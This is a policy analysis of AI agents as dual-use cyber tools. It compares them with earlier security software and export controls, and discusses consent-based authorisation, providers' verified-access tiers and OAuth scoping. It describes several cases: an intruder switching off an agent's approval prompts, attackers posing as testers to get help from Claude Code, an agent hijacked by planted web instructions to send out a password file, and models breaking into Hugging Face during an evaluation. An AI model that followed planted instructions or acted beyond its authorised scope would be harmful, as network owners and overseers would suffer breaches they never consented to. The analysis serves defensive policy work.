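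This works less well when nobody sells anything. The Thai ministry's intruder downloaded Hermes, a general assistant, turned off its approval requests and gave it tasks. The intruder had arguably adapted Hermes for crime, but the only evidence would be the instructions and scripts on the intruder's own server. By the time investigators found them, the break-in had already happened and was itself a crime, so a separate offence of adapting the tool would add little. Laws about tools are most useful before an attack, when police find a program on sale or on someone's computer. At that stage, an unmodified copy of Hermes gives police no evidence of criminal purpose.

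Design purpose is good evidence of how people use an agent built for a narrow task. If an agent's makers built it only to evade alarms and advertised it to thieves, its users are probably thieves, apart from a few researchers studying it. For a general agent, the makers' purpose is almost no evidence of what a particular user intends, because people with very different aims use the same benign design.

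Reading the user's prompt would be of limited help, since a hired tester and a thief can make the same request. A thief who expects the model to refuse has a reason to copy the tester's wording, much as the operators in the Taiwan campaign reportedly did.

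## How other dual-use software has been handled

Companies and governments dealt with dual-use software long before AI agents existed, and their efforts are old enough to have results. Some makers of security-testing tools published them, while others sold them only to customers they selected. The United States limited exports of encryption, and a group of countries later limited exports of software that breaks into computers.

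### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit is a free, open-source program for delivering exploits. The user picks a target and a module from its library, which consists mostly of modules written for particular known weaknesses. Happe and colleagues describe a long dispute among security professionals over whether to release such tools. Supporters of "full disclosure" publish tools and weaknesses so that defenders have to act. Software vendors have generally preferred researchers to report weaknesses to them privately and publish after they are fixed.

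Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. It places a small program on a machine, which the tester then controls from a server elsewhere. Its owner, Fortra, tried to sell it only to legitimate customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. But criminals stole older versions and made "cracked" copies that work without a licence.

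In 2021, attackers used one of these cracked copies against Ireland's public health service, taking over more than 80% of its IT system and forcing an organisation of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Health-ISAC's *You have to innovate because the cybercriminal is always innovating* links cracked copies to 68 ransomware attacks on health organisations in 19 countries.

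In 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat warnings, to seize and block servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a police operation called Morpheus, which reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and got 593 of them taken down. By early 2025, the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years, according to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*. Taking down a detected copy took, on average, under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

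Counts from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, were much less encouraging at the time. Every six months it reports how many servers it has found controlling infected machines, and which software they use. The table combines figures from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of its *Botnet Threat Update*. Sliver is an open-source tool that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Both |
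| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

When Fortra announced an 80% fall in cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Spamhaus's count of servers running it was only about a third below its late-2023 level and was rising. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one cracked copy can run many servers. The Spamhaus figures here also begin after the court order, so they may miss an early drop.

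The large fall came in 2026, when the count for Cobalt Strike dropped by 68% in six months and Sliver took first place. Spamhaus leaves open whether the takedowns finally worked or criminals changed tools. A switch to Sliver can't explain the whole fall, because Sliver gained only 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341. But Spamhaus also found 30% fewer control servers of every kind in that period, so some of the fall probably had causes that weren't specific to Cobalt Strike.

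Other evidence suggests that the switch away from Cobalt Strike had begun earlier. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* reports that Cobalt Strike made up about half of the offensive security tools its analysts detected in 2025, a smaller share than before, while several competing tools grew. But the analysts had also started looking for more tools, which by itself would reduce Cobalt Strike's share.

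Vetting did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, who cracked it even though Metasploit was free. The takedowns probably made it less attractive, but they depended on a company with a product to protect and a legal claim against people who copied it. Sliver and Hermes have licences that let anyone copy them, so there are no unauthorised copies for a court to act against.

### Encryption

In 1954, the United States put encryption on its Munitions List of military goods that need an export licence. Almost all customers for encryption were military at the time. By the 1960s, banks wanted it to protect money transfers, and by the 1990s anyone buying something online needed it.

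The export rules of the 1990s mainly limited the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Exporters could easily get approval for 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion of these, and one modern computer can try them all in days. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, an American one with keys of up to 128 bits and an international one with 40-bit keys. There are 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

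A rule meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners also left most Americans less secure, because getting the stronger version took enough effort that they ended up with the weaker one.

US export controls didn't keep strong encryption from foreigners. The programmer Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, and companies abroad could sell strong encryption without US approval. Civil libertarians challenged the controls in court, and American companies complained that they were losing customers.

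In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Until 1999, exporters could sell 56-bit products only if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to get the key. In 2000, the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a classification process, and made an exception for published source code. The lighter rules that remain include licences for military encryption, restrictions on a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, and a one-time review or notice for some other products.

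Encryption key length was about as suitable for regulation as any property of software, because officials could measure it and nobody could dispute the result. The rule limiting it still failed because too many harmless people needed encryption software and copying it was free.

The encryption case is weaker evidence for leaving agents unregulated than it might seem. Encryption mostly protects the person using it. Governments lost the ability to read some messages, which is very different from an intruder gaining access to a hospital's computer systems.

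### Intrusion software and spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a voluntary agreement under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members extended these controls to "intrusion software", which is designed to defeat a computer's protections and extract data. They wanted to stop Western companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights.

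The controls covered systems for producing and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. Security researchers objected that this included much of their ordinary work. Someone who explains a software weakness to a colleague abroad, or reports one to a foreign company for a reward, is passing on knowledge that could help someone write intrusion software. Large technology companies, including Google and Facebook, also objected in 2015.

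The United States declined to implement the controls as written, and in 2017 Wassenaar members narrowed them to allow benign security work. Happe and colleagues conclude from this that any future export controls should explicitly exempt research, define what they cover narrowly and involve security professionals in drafting them.

Wassenaar members are supposed to consider whether an item is available elsewhere, whether they can control its export, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. Encryption could be specified clearly, but it was available elsewhere and members couldn't control its export. Intrusion software was hard to specify because a penetration tester and a spy can use the same program. All three criteria would be obstacles to listing an open-source agent. Changing the list has also become harder, because changes require consensus and Russia, a member, blocked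 most proposals in 2022 and 2023.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, whose broad definition Hähnel quotes, also covers intrusion software. Happe and colleagues report similar complaints that it hinders research. A government can also require a licence for a surveillance product that isn't on the regulation's control list if the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The same product could then need a licence for one buyer and not for another.

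Britain and France went further in this direction when they started the Pall Mall Process in 2024. These talks deal with the market for commercial hacking tools, which includes spyware, software weaknesses for sale and hackers for hire. About 100 countries have bought such things, according to a UK intelligence estimate in Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

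The Pall Mall Process (2025) published its first result, a voluntary code for governments, in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it. Under the code, an export licence should cover a specific end-user and a defined lawful purpose, and governments should explore ways to bar irresponsible vendors from public contracts. Governments should also say clearly what counts as legitimate use in penetration testing and research, which addresses much of what researchers disliked about the 2013 controls.

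On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, adopted guidelines for commercial hacking companies. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that under the guidelines companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. There are no penalties for companies that don't comply, but governments, which buy the tools and license their export, are supposed to put pressure on them.

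That pressure may be weak. Most of the 43 countries represented at the conference did not sign, according to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, don't take part. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that without a way to hold signatories to account, the governments' code is "a mere declaration of intent". Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights, objects to the process itself, saying it normalises spyware by treating its use as something to manage.

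Defenders of the process can argue that a small group of willing governments gets more done than a large one, and that some of the signatories are major customers. A spyware company that loses government contracts loses most of its market. This leverage is an advantage over the Wassenaar approach, but it doesn't apply to free software, because there are no contracts to cancel.

### Controlling an item, a buyer or a use

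Controls on an item are best suited to things that officials can identify by inspection and that few harmless people need. Most dual-use software doesn't meet both conditions. Encryption was easy to identify but widely needed, and intrusion software was hard to define. The companies and people who complied were disproportionately those nobody was worried about, such as Netscape and the researchers who asked whether they needed a licence to send an email.

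Vetting buyers avoids this problem because approved testers can have the full product, but it works only while the seller controls every copy. After Fortra lost control of old versions, its vetting affected only honest customers.

Controls on use address harm most directly. In Operation Morpheus, police only had to decide whether someone was using a particular server for crime, not whether Cobalt Strike was a good or bad product. But these controls usually take effect late. An average takedown time of under two weeks is quick compared with the attack on Ireland's health service, where the intruders moved through the network for weeks, but the agents in the Taiwan campaign did their work in four days.

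These approaches can support one another. Cobalt Strike's vetting of buyers didn't stop cracked copies from spreading widely, but it made takedowns simpler because a cracked copy was clearly illegitimate. A provider that finds Sliver, which is open source, on a customer's server has to work out whether the customer is a tester.

### Three ways agents may differ from older tools

Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents are a new kind of offensive tool, because three limits on older tools have loosened together.

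An agent's actions are unpredictable. Running Metasploit or the vulnerability scanner Nessus twice against the same machine will give nearly the same results, whereas an agent's language model may choose different steps each time. If a user asks for the reason behind a step, the explanation the model generates may be unrelated to how the step was chosen. Someone can also replace the model after the agent is released.

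An agent's impact is open-ended because it pursues a general goal and isn't limited to exploiting one weakness. A web page with planted instructions could cause it to attack a site its user never meant to target.

Finally, it is hard to say who the users will be. People used to need years of training to do this work, and they usually picked up the profession's ethics as they trained. Someone who types a request gets neither the skill to judge what the agent is doing nor the professional habits that might have restrained them.

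Happe and colleagues accept that each of these has happened before. They compare agents with three older tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash.

| Tool | Unpredictable actions? | Open-ended impact? | Users hard to limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzer | Yes, nobody knows what it will find | No, it produces only a list of findings | No, it needs serious infrastructure |
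| Scanner in a power plant | No | Yes, it can upset delicate machinery | No, few people can reach the plant's network |
| Metasploit | No, it has a fixed set of modules | No, the user chooses each target | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument is that when one limit loosens, the others can compensate, but not if all three disappear at once. For example, a plant can tolerate a risky scanner if only a few careful engineers are able to run it.

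The precedents are less clear-cut than this. Good fuzzers are free and run on an ordinary computer, so their users are limited mainly by the skill needed to turn a crash into an attack. The scanner is limited by how few people can reach the plant's network, and that would limit an agent too. Having a Metasploit user choose each target limits accidents but not misuse, because a criminal can choose a hospital. The people who attacked Ireland's health service did enormous harm with a predictable tool.

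Some older software also loosened two of the three limits. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, so its author can't know where it will end up, and once the code is public almost anyone can release it again. But a worm does the same thing on every machine it reaches, so a defender who has studied one copy knows what to expect from the rest. The claim that no earlier class of tool loosened all three limits therefore seems right, although going from two to three is a smaller change than going from one to three.

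How far an agent loosens each limit depends on how people run it. If a company hosts the model, checks its customers and lets the agent connect only to machines on a list, the users are known and most of the impact stays on those machines. The agent is still unpredictable, but it is not so different from a fuzzer. If someone runs Hermes on their own server with an open model, all three limits are loose. Happe and colleagues describe the second case well, but the first also fits their definition of an agent.

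The evidence on users is mixed too. In the Thai case, the operator already had access to the ministry and wrote scripts for its internal systems, which takes more skill than a beginner has. Agents have probably made it possible for more people to carry out an intrusion, but the known cases don't yet show that anyone can.

### Nobody in particular to warn

Researchers who write an exploit can follow a well-tested routine of telling the maker of the vulnerable software, waiting for a fix and then publishing. Happe and colleagues point out that this is practically impossible for a general agent. Because the agent isn't aimed at a particular weakness, there is no single vulnerable party to warn before release and no fix that would make release safe.

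Some older tools, such as Cobalt Strike and fuzzers, also don't depend on a particular weakness. Metasploit is in between, because its developers can hold back a module until a patch is released while keeping the framework public. Agents are new in that they may both find and exploit a weakness, including one that nobody knew about when the agent was released.

Part of the old routine for reporting software vulnerabilities still applies. Happe and colleagues say that anyone whose agent finds a weakness should report it privately, as if a person had found it. Developers can also warn many parties at once by giving defenders the agent first, as Anthropic did when Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. This helps organisations that are large enough to get early access and quick enough to use it, but a small company running a forgotten web server wouldn't be offered access.

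### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers seem likely to switch agents much as they switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver. If providers make hosted models hard to misuse, attackers can move to open ones, which are only some months behind. Restrictions can still give defenders useful time, since criminals seem to have gone on cracking Cobalt Strike for years before they turned to Sliver in large numbers. But judging such a policy by how rarely attackers use one product would miss those who switched to another, just as looking only at the Cobalt Strike column would miss the move to Sliver.

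Hosted agents are easier to control than any of this older software in one respect. A copied harness needs a model to work, and if that model runs on a provider's computers, the provider can watch what the agent does and cut it off. Sellers of encryption in the 1990s had no such control, and a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike works without Fortra.

The cracked copies were old versions, which fell behind as Fortra improved the product and defenders learned to recognise them. But an old copy of an open-source harness can keep up, because its owner can connect a newer model.

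The older controls also dealt almost entirely with misuse. Wassenaar members worried about repressive governments, and Fortra about thieves. Unintended harm was a minor issue because the tools carried out their users' commands, though a scanner occasionally crashed a machine. An agent, however, can misread an address range, follow an outsider's instructions or copy files that nobody asked for, even when a vetted customer runs it for a lawful purpose. Vetting also doesn't establish whether a network's owner has agreed to let the customer in, and this gap matters more as agents act on more people's systems.

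## Authorisation: whose permission counts, and who can check it

A vetted tester who attacks the wrong company's network is still breaking in. The tester needs the network owner's agreement, which is separate from the accounts and passwords that make the work possible. People call both "permission", but an agent can have either one without the other.

### Consent and delegated permission

Consent means that the owner of a system, or the person affected, agrees to what the agent does. Delegated permission is technical access, such as an account. An action is fully authorised only if it has both. The four runs of the network-checking agent cover three of the four possible combinations of consent and delegated permission, and an ordinary intruder is an example of the fourth.

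| | With delegated permission | Without delegated permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Owner consents** | (a) The administrator checks the company's machines from an administrator's account | (b) The hired tester attacks from outside, with a contract but no account |
| **Owner does not consent** | (c) The thief logs in with a stolen password; (d) the hijacked agent sends out the password file from the administrator's account | An intruder with no contract and no password gets in through an unrepaired weakness |

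Run (d) moves to a different cell on its fortieth turn. The company agrees to everything the agent does in the first thirty-nine turns. On the fortieth, the agent still has the administrator's account, but it sends the password file to a stranger, which nobody at the company agreed to. Authorisation therefore applies to single actions, and an agent can lose it partway through a run.

By this definition, the hired tester in (b) is only half authorised. That is deliberate, because the company is paying to learn whether someone without an account can get in. Security professionals still call such a test "authorised", meaning the owner consented, and AI companies use the word the same way in their rules for security work.

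A server checks only delegated permission, which is why the stolen password works in (c).

### The same commands under different contracts

A penetration tester and an intruder may run the same scan, guess the same passwords and exploit the same weakness. The difference is that the tester has a contract, which normally specifies which machines they may attack, on which dates and by which methods. Suppose a company's contract with a tester covers 200 addresses until 15 March. Scanning one of them on 16 March would be outside the contract, even though the same scan was allowed on 14 March. Attacking the payroll supplier's server, which the company's network connects to, would be outside the contract on either day. The company couldn't have included that server, because only the supplier can consent to an attack on it.

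It isn't always obvious who can consent. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, including by trying to enter courthouses at night. A county sheriff arrested two of the testers inside one, arguing that the county owned the building and the state had no right to let anyone break in. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. The same problem is more common on computer networks, because a company's data may sit on rented machines, next to other customers' data, in software that a third company runs.

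### What the law treats as unauthorised access

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid log-in to a database of licence plates. He searched it for an acquaintance in return for money, which broke his department's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the search did not exceed his authorised access and so was not a crime under the act.

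On the Court's reading, people exceed their access if they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not if they misuse information they are entitled to see. The opinion compares access to a gate that is either up or down. The Court reasoned that if the act covered every breach of an employer's rules, it would make criminals of people who read the news on a work computer. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

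If only technical barriers count, nothing may be off limits to an agent using an administrator's account that opens every folder, even where the company has told its staff to keep out of the personnel files. If written policies count, the same account is subject to many restrictions that neither the server nor the agent enforces.

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if a person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and doesn't have consent from someone who is. In 1999 the House of Lords heard the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her, but opened others and passed on details that accomplices used to forge cards. The Lords held that consent to read some accounts does not extend to others of the same kind. The basic offence also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, so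 an administrator whose agent misread an address range would probably not have committed it.

Under both laws, a working password is no defence for the thief in (c). Planting the web page in (d) also fits the British offence quite well, since that offence covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to get at data without consent, and the outsider did so through somebody else's agent.

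A user's consent may also conflict with a platform's. Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place, had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts. In 2016 a US appeals court held that Power's access became unauthorised when it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can keep the visitor out despite the friend's permission. People who send agents to shop or read mail for them are in much the same position as Power's users, though the decision came before *Van Buren* and may not settle the question.

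### When consent is not enough

*Van Buren* also shows that access can be lawful even when its purpose is harmful. Owners can consent to many things that hurt other people. For example, a company might have an agent delete records from its own servers to hide them from a court, or search its own customer database for people to blackmail.

The harder case for AI companies is research on one's own machines. Anyone can install a popular web browser and have an agent look for a way to break into it. This attacks only their own computer, so they need nobody else's consent, and at this stage an honest researcher and a future thief have the same right to do it. But the finished exploit would also work on everyone else's copy of the browser.

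Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the rules under which the company relaxes its safeguards for security professionals, bars some acts regardless of who consents to them, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and physical damage. It also bars any request with stated malicious intent, though few malicious users will state their intent.

### What the model cannot check

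A model has only text from which to judge whether a system's owner has consented to a test. A user's statement that "I have permission to test this network" is almost worthless as evidence, because an attacker can type it as easily as a legitimate tester. Asking for the contract helps only a little, because an attacker can forge one. Approval prompts don't show that the owner has consented, because they go to the agent's user. Happe and colleagues therefore call human approval a safety measure, not a security measure.

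A model that judges authorisation from text alone can therefore make two errors, and both have happened on a serious scale. The first is helping people it should refuse. Claude Code did this in a 2025 espionage campaign, when attackers falsely presented their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and said it targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

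The opposite error occurred in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a few days later that its own models had done this during an evaluation. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on their own machines. It did in hours what would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

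Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way round the safeguards. That was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already running programmes for verified defenders. But a company needs such access before a break-in starts, and Hugging Face doesn't mention having any.

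A more suspicious model helps fewer thieves but refuses more honest testers. To reduce both errors at once, a provider needs evidence that honest testers can produce more easily than thieves can.

### Checking the person instead

The companies have mainly responded by checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber skills are dual-use, so risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it announced plans to extend the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled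 programs without their source code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access tiers affect two requests. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. With default access, the system blocked the request or offered a harmless substitute. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit. The second asked the system to use the exploit on a live website. GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local test copy. The published request didn't show who owned the live site, so the system relied on the user's tier in place of the owner's consent.

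In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, by then part of a programme called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a log-in or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all the restriction on these requests therefore came from the model's own training. Removing the filters helped Blue users more with the many milder requests that only the filters had blocked.

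In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied, on request, a program that gets round the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. Using the program is ordinary work during a security test of a client's Mac, but using it on a stranger's Mac is theft of log-ins.

The newest version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers have it so far, and the rest are due to get it within weeks. Researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 weaknesses in Linux, which many servers run on, and 588 of those weaknesses were previously unknown. OpenAI rates its cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework.

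### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic began with far fewer users. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It wanted these organisations to repair the most widely used software before attackers had anything comparable.

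In August Anthropic offered some of the benefit of Claude Mythos 5 more widely by letting business customers have it scan their code and propose repairs, though they couldn't put questions to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is one in which the user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested repair or an alert can't ask the model for an exploit instead. This reasoning seems right but incomplete, because the proposed repairs also show where the code is vulnerable. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own files, so somebody still has to check whose code it is.

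Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered direct access in three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming weaknesses | Penetration testing, building attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
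| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for the lowest tier prove their identity and describe their work. For the middle tier, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or published research, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and has moved the Glasswing members into it. Work for outside clients needs separate approval.

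Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which according to Shao gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. By late 2026, then, all three leading American developers were giving verified defenders help that they refused to the public. Conversely, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as a possible risk.

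### From the person to the target

An identity check is much better evidence than a user's word. If 90% of testers pass one and only 10% of attackers do, passing multiplies the odds that a user is honest by nine. But it is evidence about the person, not about whether a particular test is authorised. A tester with every certificate on Anthropic's list can still misread a contract, carry on after it ends or take revenge on a former employer. Applicants confirm that each test has approval, but they do so only once, when applying, and the model cannot check that promise against a particular target months later.

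GPT-6 Cyber partly closes this gap. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays within the scope researchers set. When OpenAI tested it without its usual safety instructions, the model strayed outside its limits in about one run in 1,400, compared with about one in 18 for its predecessor, according to figures in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI has also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. These changes help an honest tester who worries about an agent straying onto a supplier's server, but they don't help if the user had no right to set the scope.

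An AI provider could ask users to prove that they control a live website before its agent attacks it. The organisations that issue security certificates for websites already do something like this. They ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site, or a particular entry in its address records, which only someone who controls the site can do. The method would fail against an intruder who already controlled the server, as in the Thai ministry case, and it would be awkward for machines that the provider can't reach from outside. Proving control also isn't quite the same as proving that the owner consents. But the check would catch a stranger asking for an attack on somebody else's website, which an identity check alone does not.

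### The case for differential access

All these programmes follow a policy called differential access, which means giving defenders more of a capability than attackers can get, or giving it to them sooner. In its mildest form, a developer releases a tool to everyone and helps important defenders adopt it. In its strictest form, only a handful of organisations may use the tool. The usual argument is that restrictions should tighten as the capability grows, and a rough calculation shows why.

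Open release of the invented agent brought defenders $5 million of extra benefit a year and did $2 million of extra harm, for a net gain of $3 million. If a verification programme let in 60% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, the benefit would fall to $3 million and the harm to $100,000. The net gain would be $2.9 million, slightly less than without the programme. The stronger model helped defenders three times as much and attackers ten times as much, so its open release did $5 million of net harm. With the same verification programme, its benefit would be $9 million and its harm $1 million, for a net gain of $8 million.

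With these admission rates, verification is worthwhile once the harm from open release exceeds about 42% of the benefit. Below that, the benefit lost by shutting out defenders is greater than the harm prevented by shutting out attackers. This supports the companies' practice of leaving code review and simple repairs open to everyone while restricting exploit-writing. The result also depends heavily on the share of honest defenders who get through, which none of the companies has published.

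There is also a precedent for including help with attacks in such programmes. Zhuo and colleagues point out that defenders have long attacked their own systems to learn what a real intruder would do, while most AI developers have concentrated on models that avoid any offensive work.

### Who gets shut out

Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification can fix this quickly when it works. A researcher who writes for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude one morning in the spring and approved the same afternoon. But security researchers complained in November that, even after approval, the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard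 USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The 2.0% completion rate in August gives that complaint some support, at least for advanced work.

Small defenders find it harder to qualify. An independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without one of the recognised accreditations must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show proof of recent work. These requirements are a sensible way to exclude new front companies set up by criminals, but they also exclude honest new firms. OpenAI, by contrast, lets individuals apply for both Daybreak levels.

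Most small businesses have nobody to run an exploit-writing model even if they could get one, so they need someone to do the work for them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf as long as the client receives only finished work. Every Firefox user benefits when Mozilla repairs the browser, whether or not they have access to a model. These measures do the least for people responsible for neglected systems that nobody else uses.

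A deeper objection is that private companies now decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI says it doesn't think anyone should make such decisions centrally, and that objective criteria should replace case-by-case judgement where possible, but a company still writes those criteria. Anthropic keeps the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. On 12 June 2026 it suddenly suspended Mythos 5 for every Glasswing partner, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. It was expanding access again by August, but defenders who relied on the model had to manage without it in the meantime. The US government also helps review the top tier, which may trouble a power company in a country that has poor relations with the United States.

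Having nobody decide isn't obviously fairer, because attackers would then get the tools on the same day as everyone else, and the small businesses that verification excludes are among the likeliest victims. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an outside body to hear appeals would answer the objection better. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent organisation might be the right long-term home for large security projects of this kind.

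### Borrowed accounts and open models

Verification moves the problem of stolen passwords from the target to the AI company, because anyone who steals a trusted tester's log-in gets the tester's privileges, just as the thief in (c) got the employee's. The companies clearly expect this. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and by default it accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests from other software only if they come from approved networks. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers and limits the number of users.

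None of that stops a verified customer from selling access. The provider's remaining defence is to watch what the account does, so Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data. Some defenders will have good reason to dislike this. Hugging Face said one advantage of GLM-5.2 was that no stolen passwords left Hugging Face's own machines. Anthropic makes an exception for some organisations' internal work, which protects their secrets but makes Anthropic less likely to notice misuse.

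Attackers who use open models avoid verification, so the programmes can only provide time for repairs, which was Glasswing's stated purpose. That time helps only defenders who are in a programme or who install the repairs it produces.

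## How permissions for deployed agents are set and enforced

An organisation uses accounts, tokens and rules to limit which files an agent may open and where it may send them. Verifying customers controls who gets access to a powerful model, but doesn't set these limits.

### One request, from user to tool

Suppose the administrator asks the agent to check the office network, and the agent needs a list of machines from the company's inventory service. The service has to verify which agent is calling (identity), whom it is acting for (delegation), what it may see (scope), and when that access expires. The company also needs a log in case something goes wrong.

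The quickest way to give an agent access to a service is to give it the administrator's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes this as a common bad habit. The service can't tell the agent from the administrator, so the agent can do everything the administrator can, and the log shows only the administrator's name.

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program use part of a service without getting the user's password. For the inventory request, it works roughly like this:

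1. The harness sends the administrator to the company's log-in service with a request for particular access, such as reading the machine list.
2. The administrator logs in there and approves the request.
3. The log-in service issues a token tied to a particular service, a set of permitted actions (its "scope") and an expiry time.
4. The harness attaches the token to the agent's request. The inventory service checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for this service and broad enough for the action, then returns the list.

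The model only has to propose fetching the list. A well-designed harness keeps the access token out of the text the model reads, so a planted sentence can't make the model repeat it.

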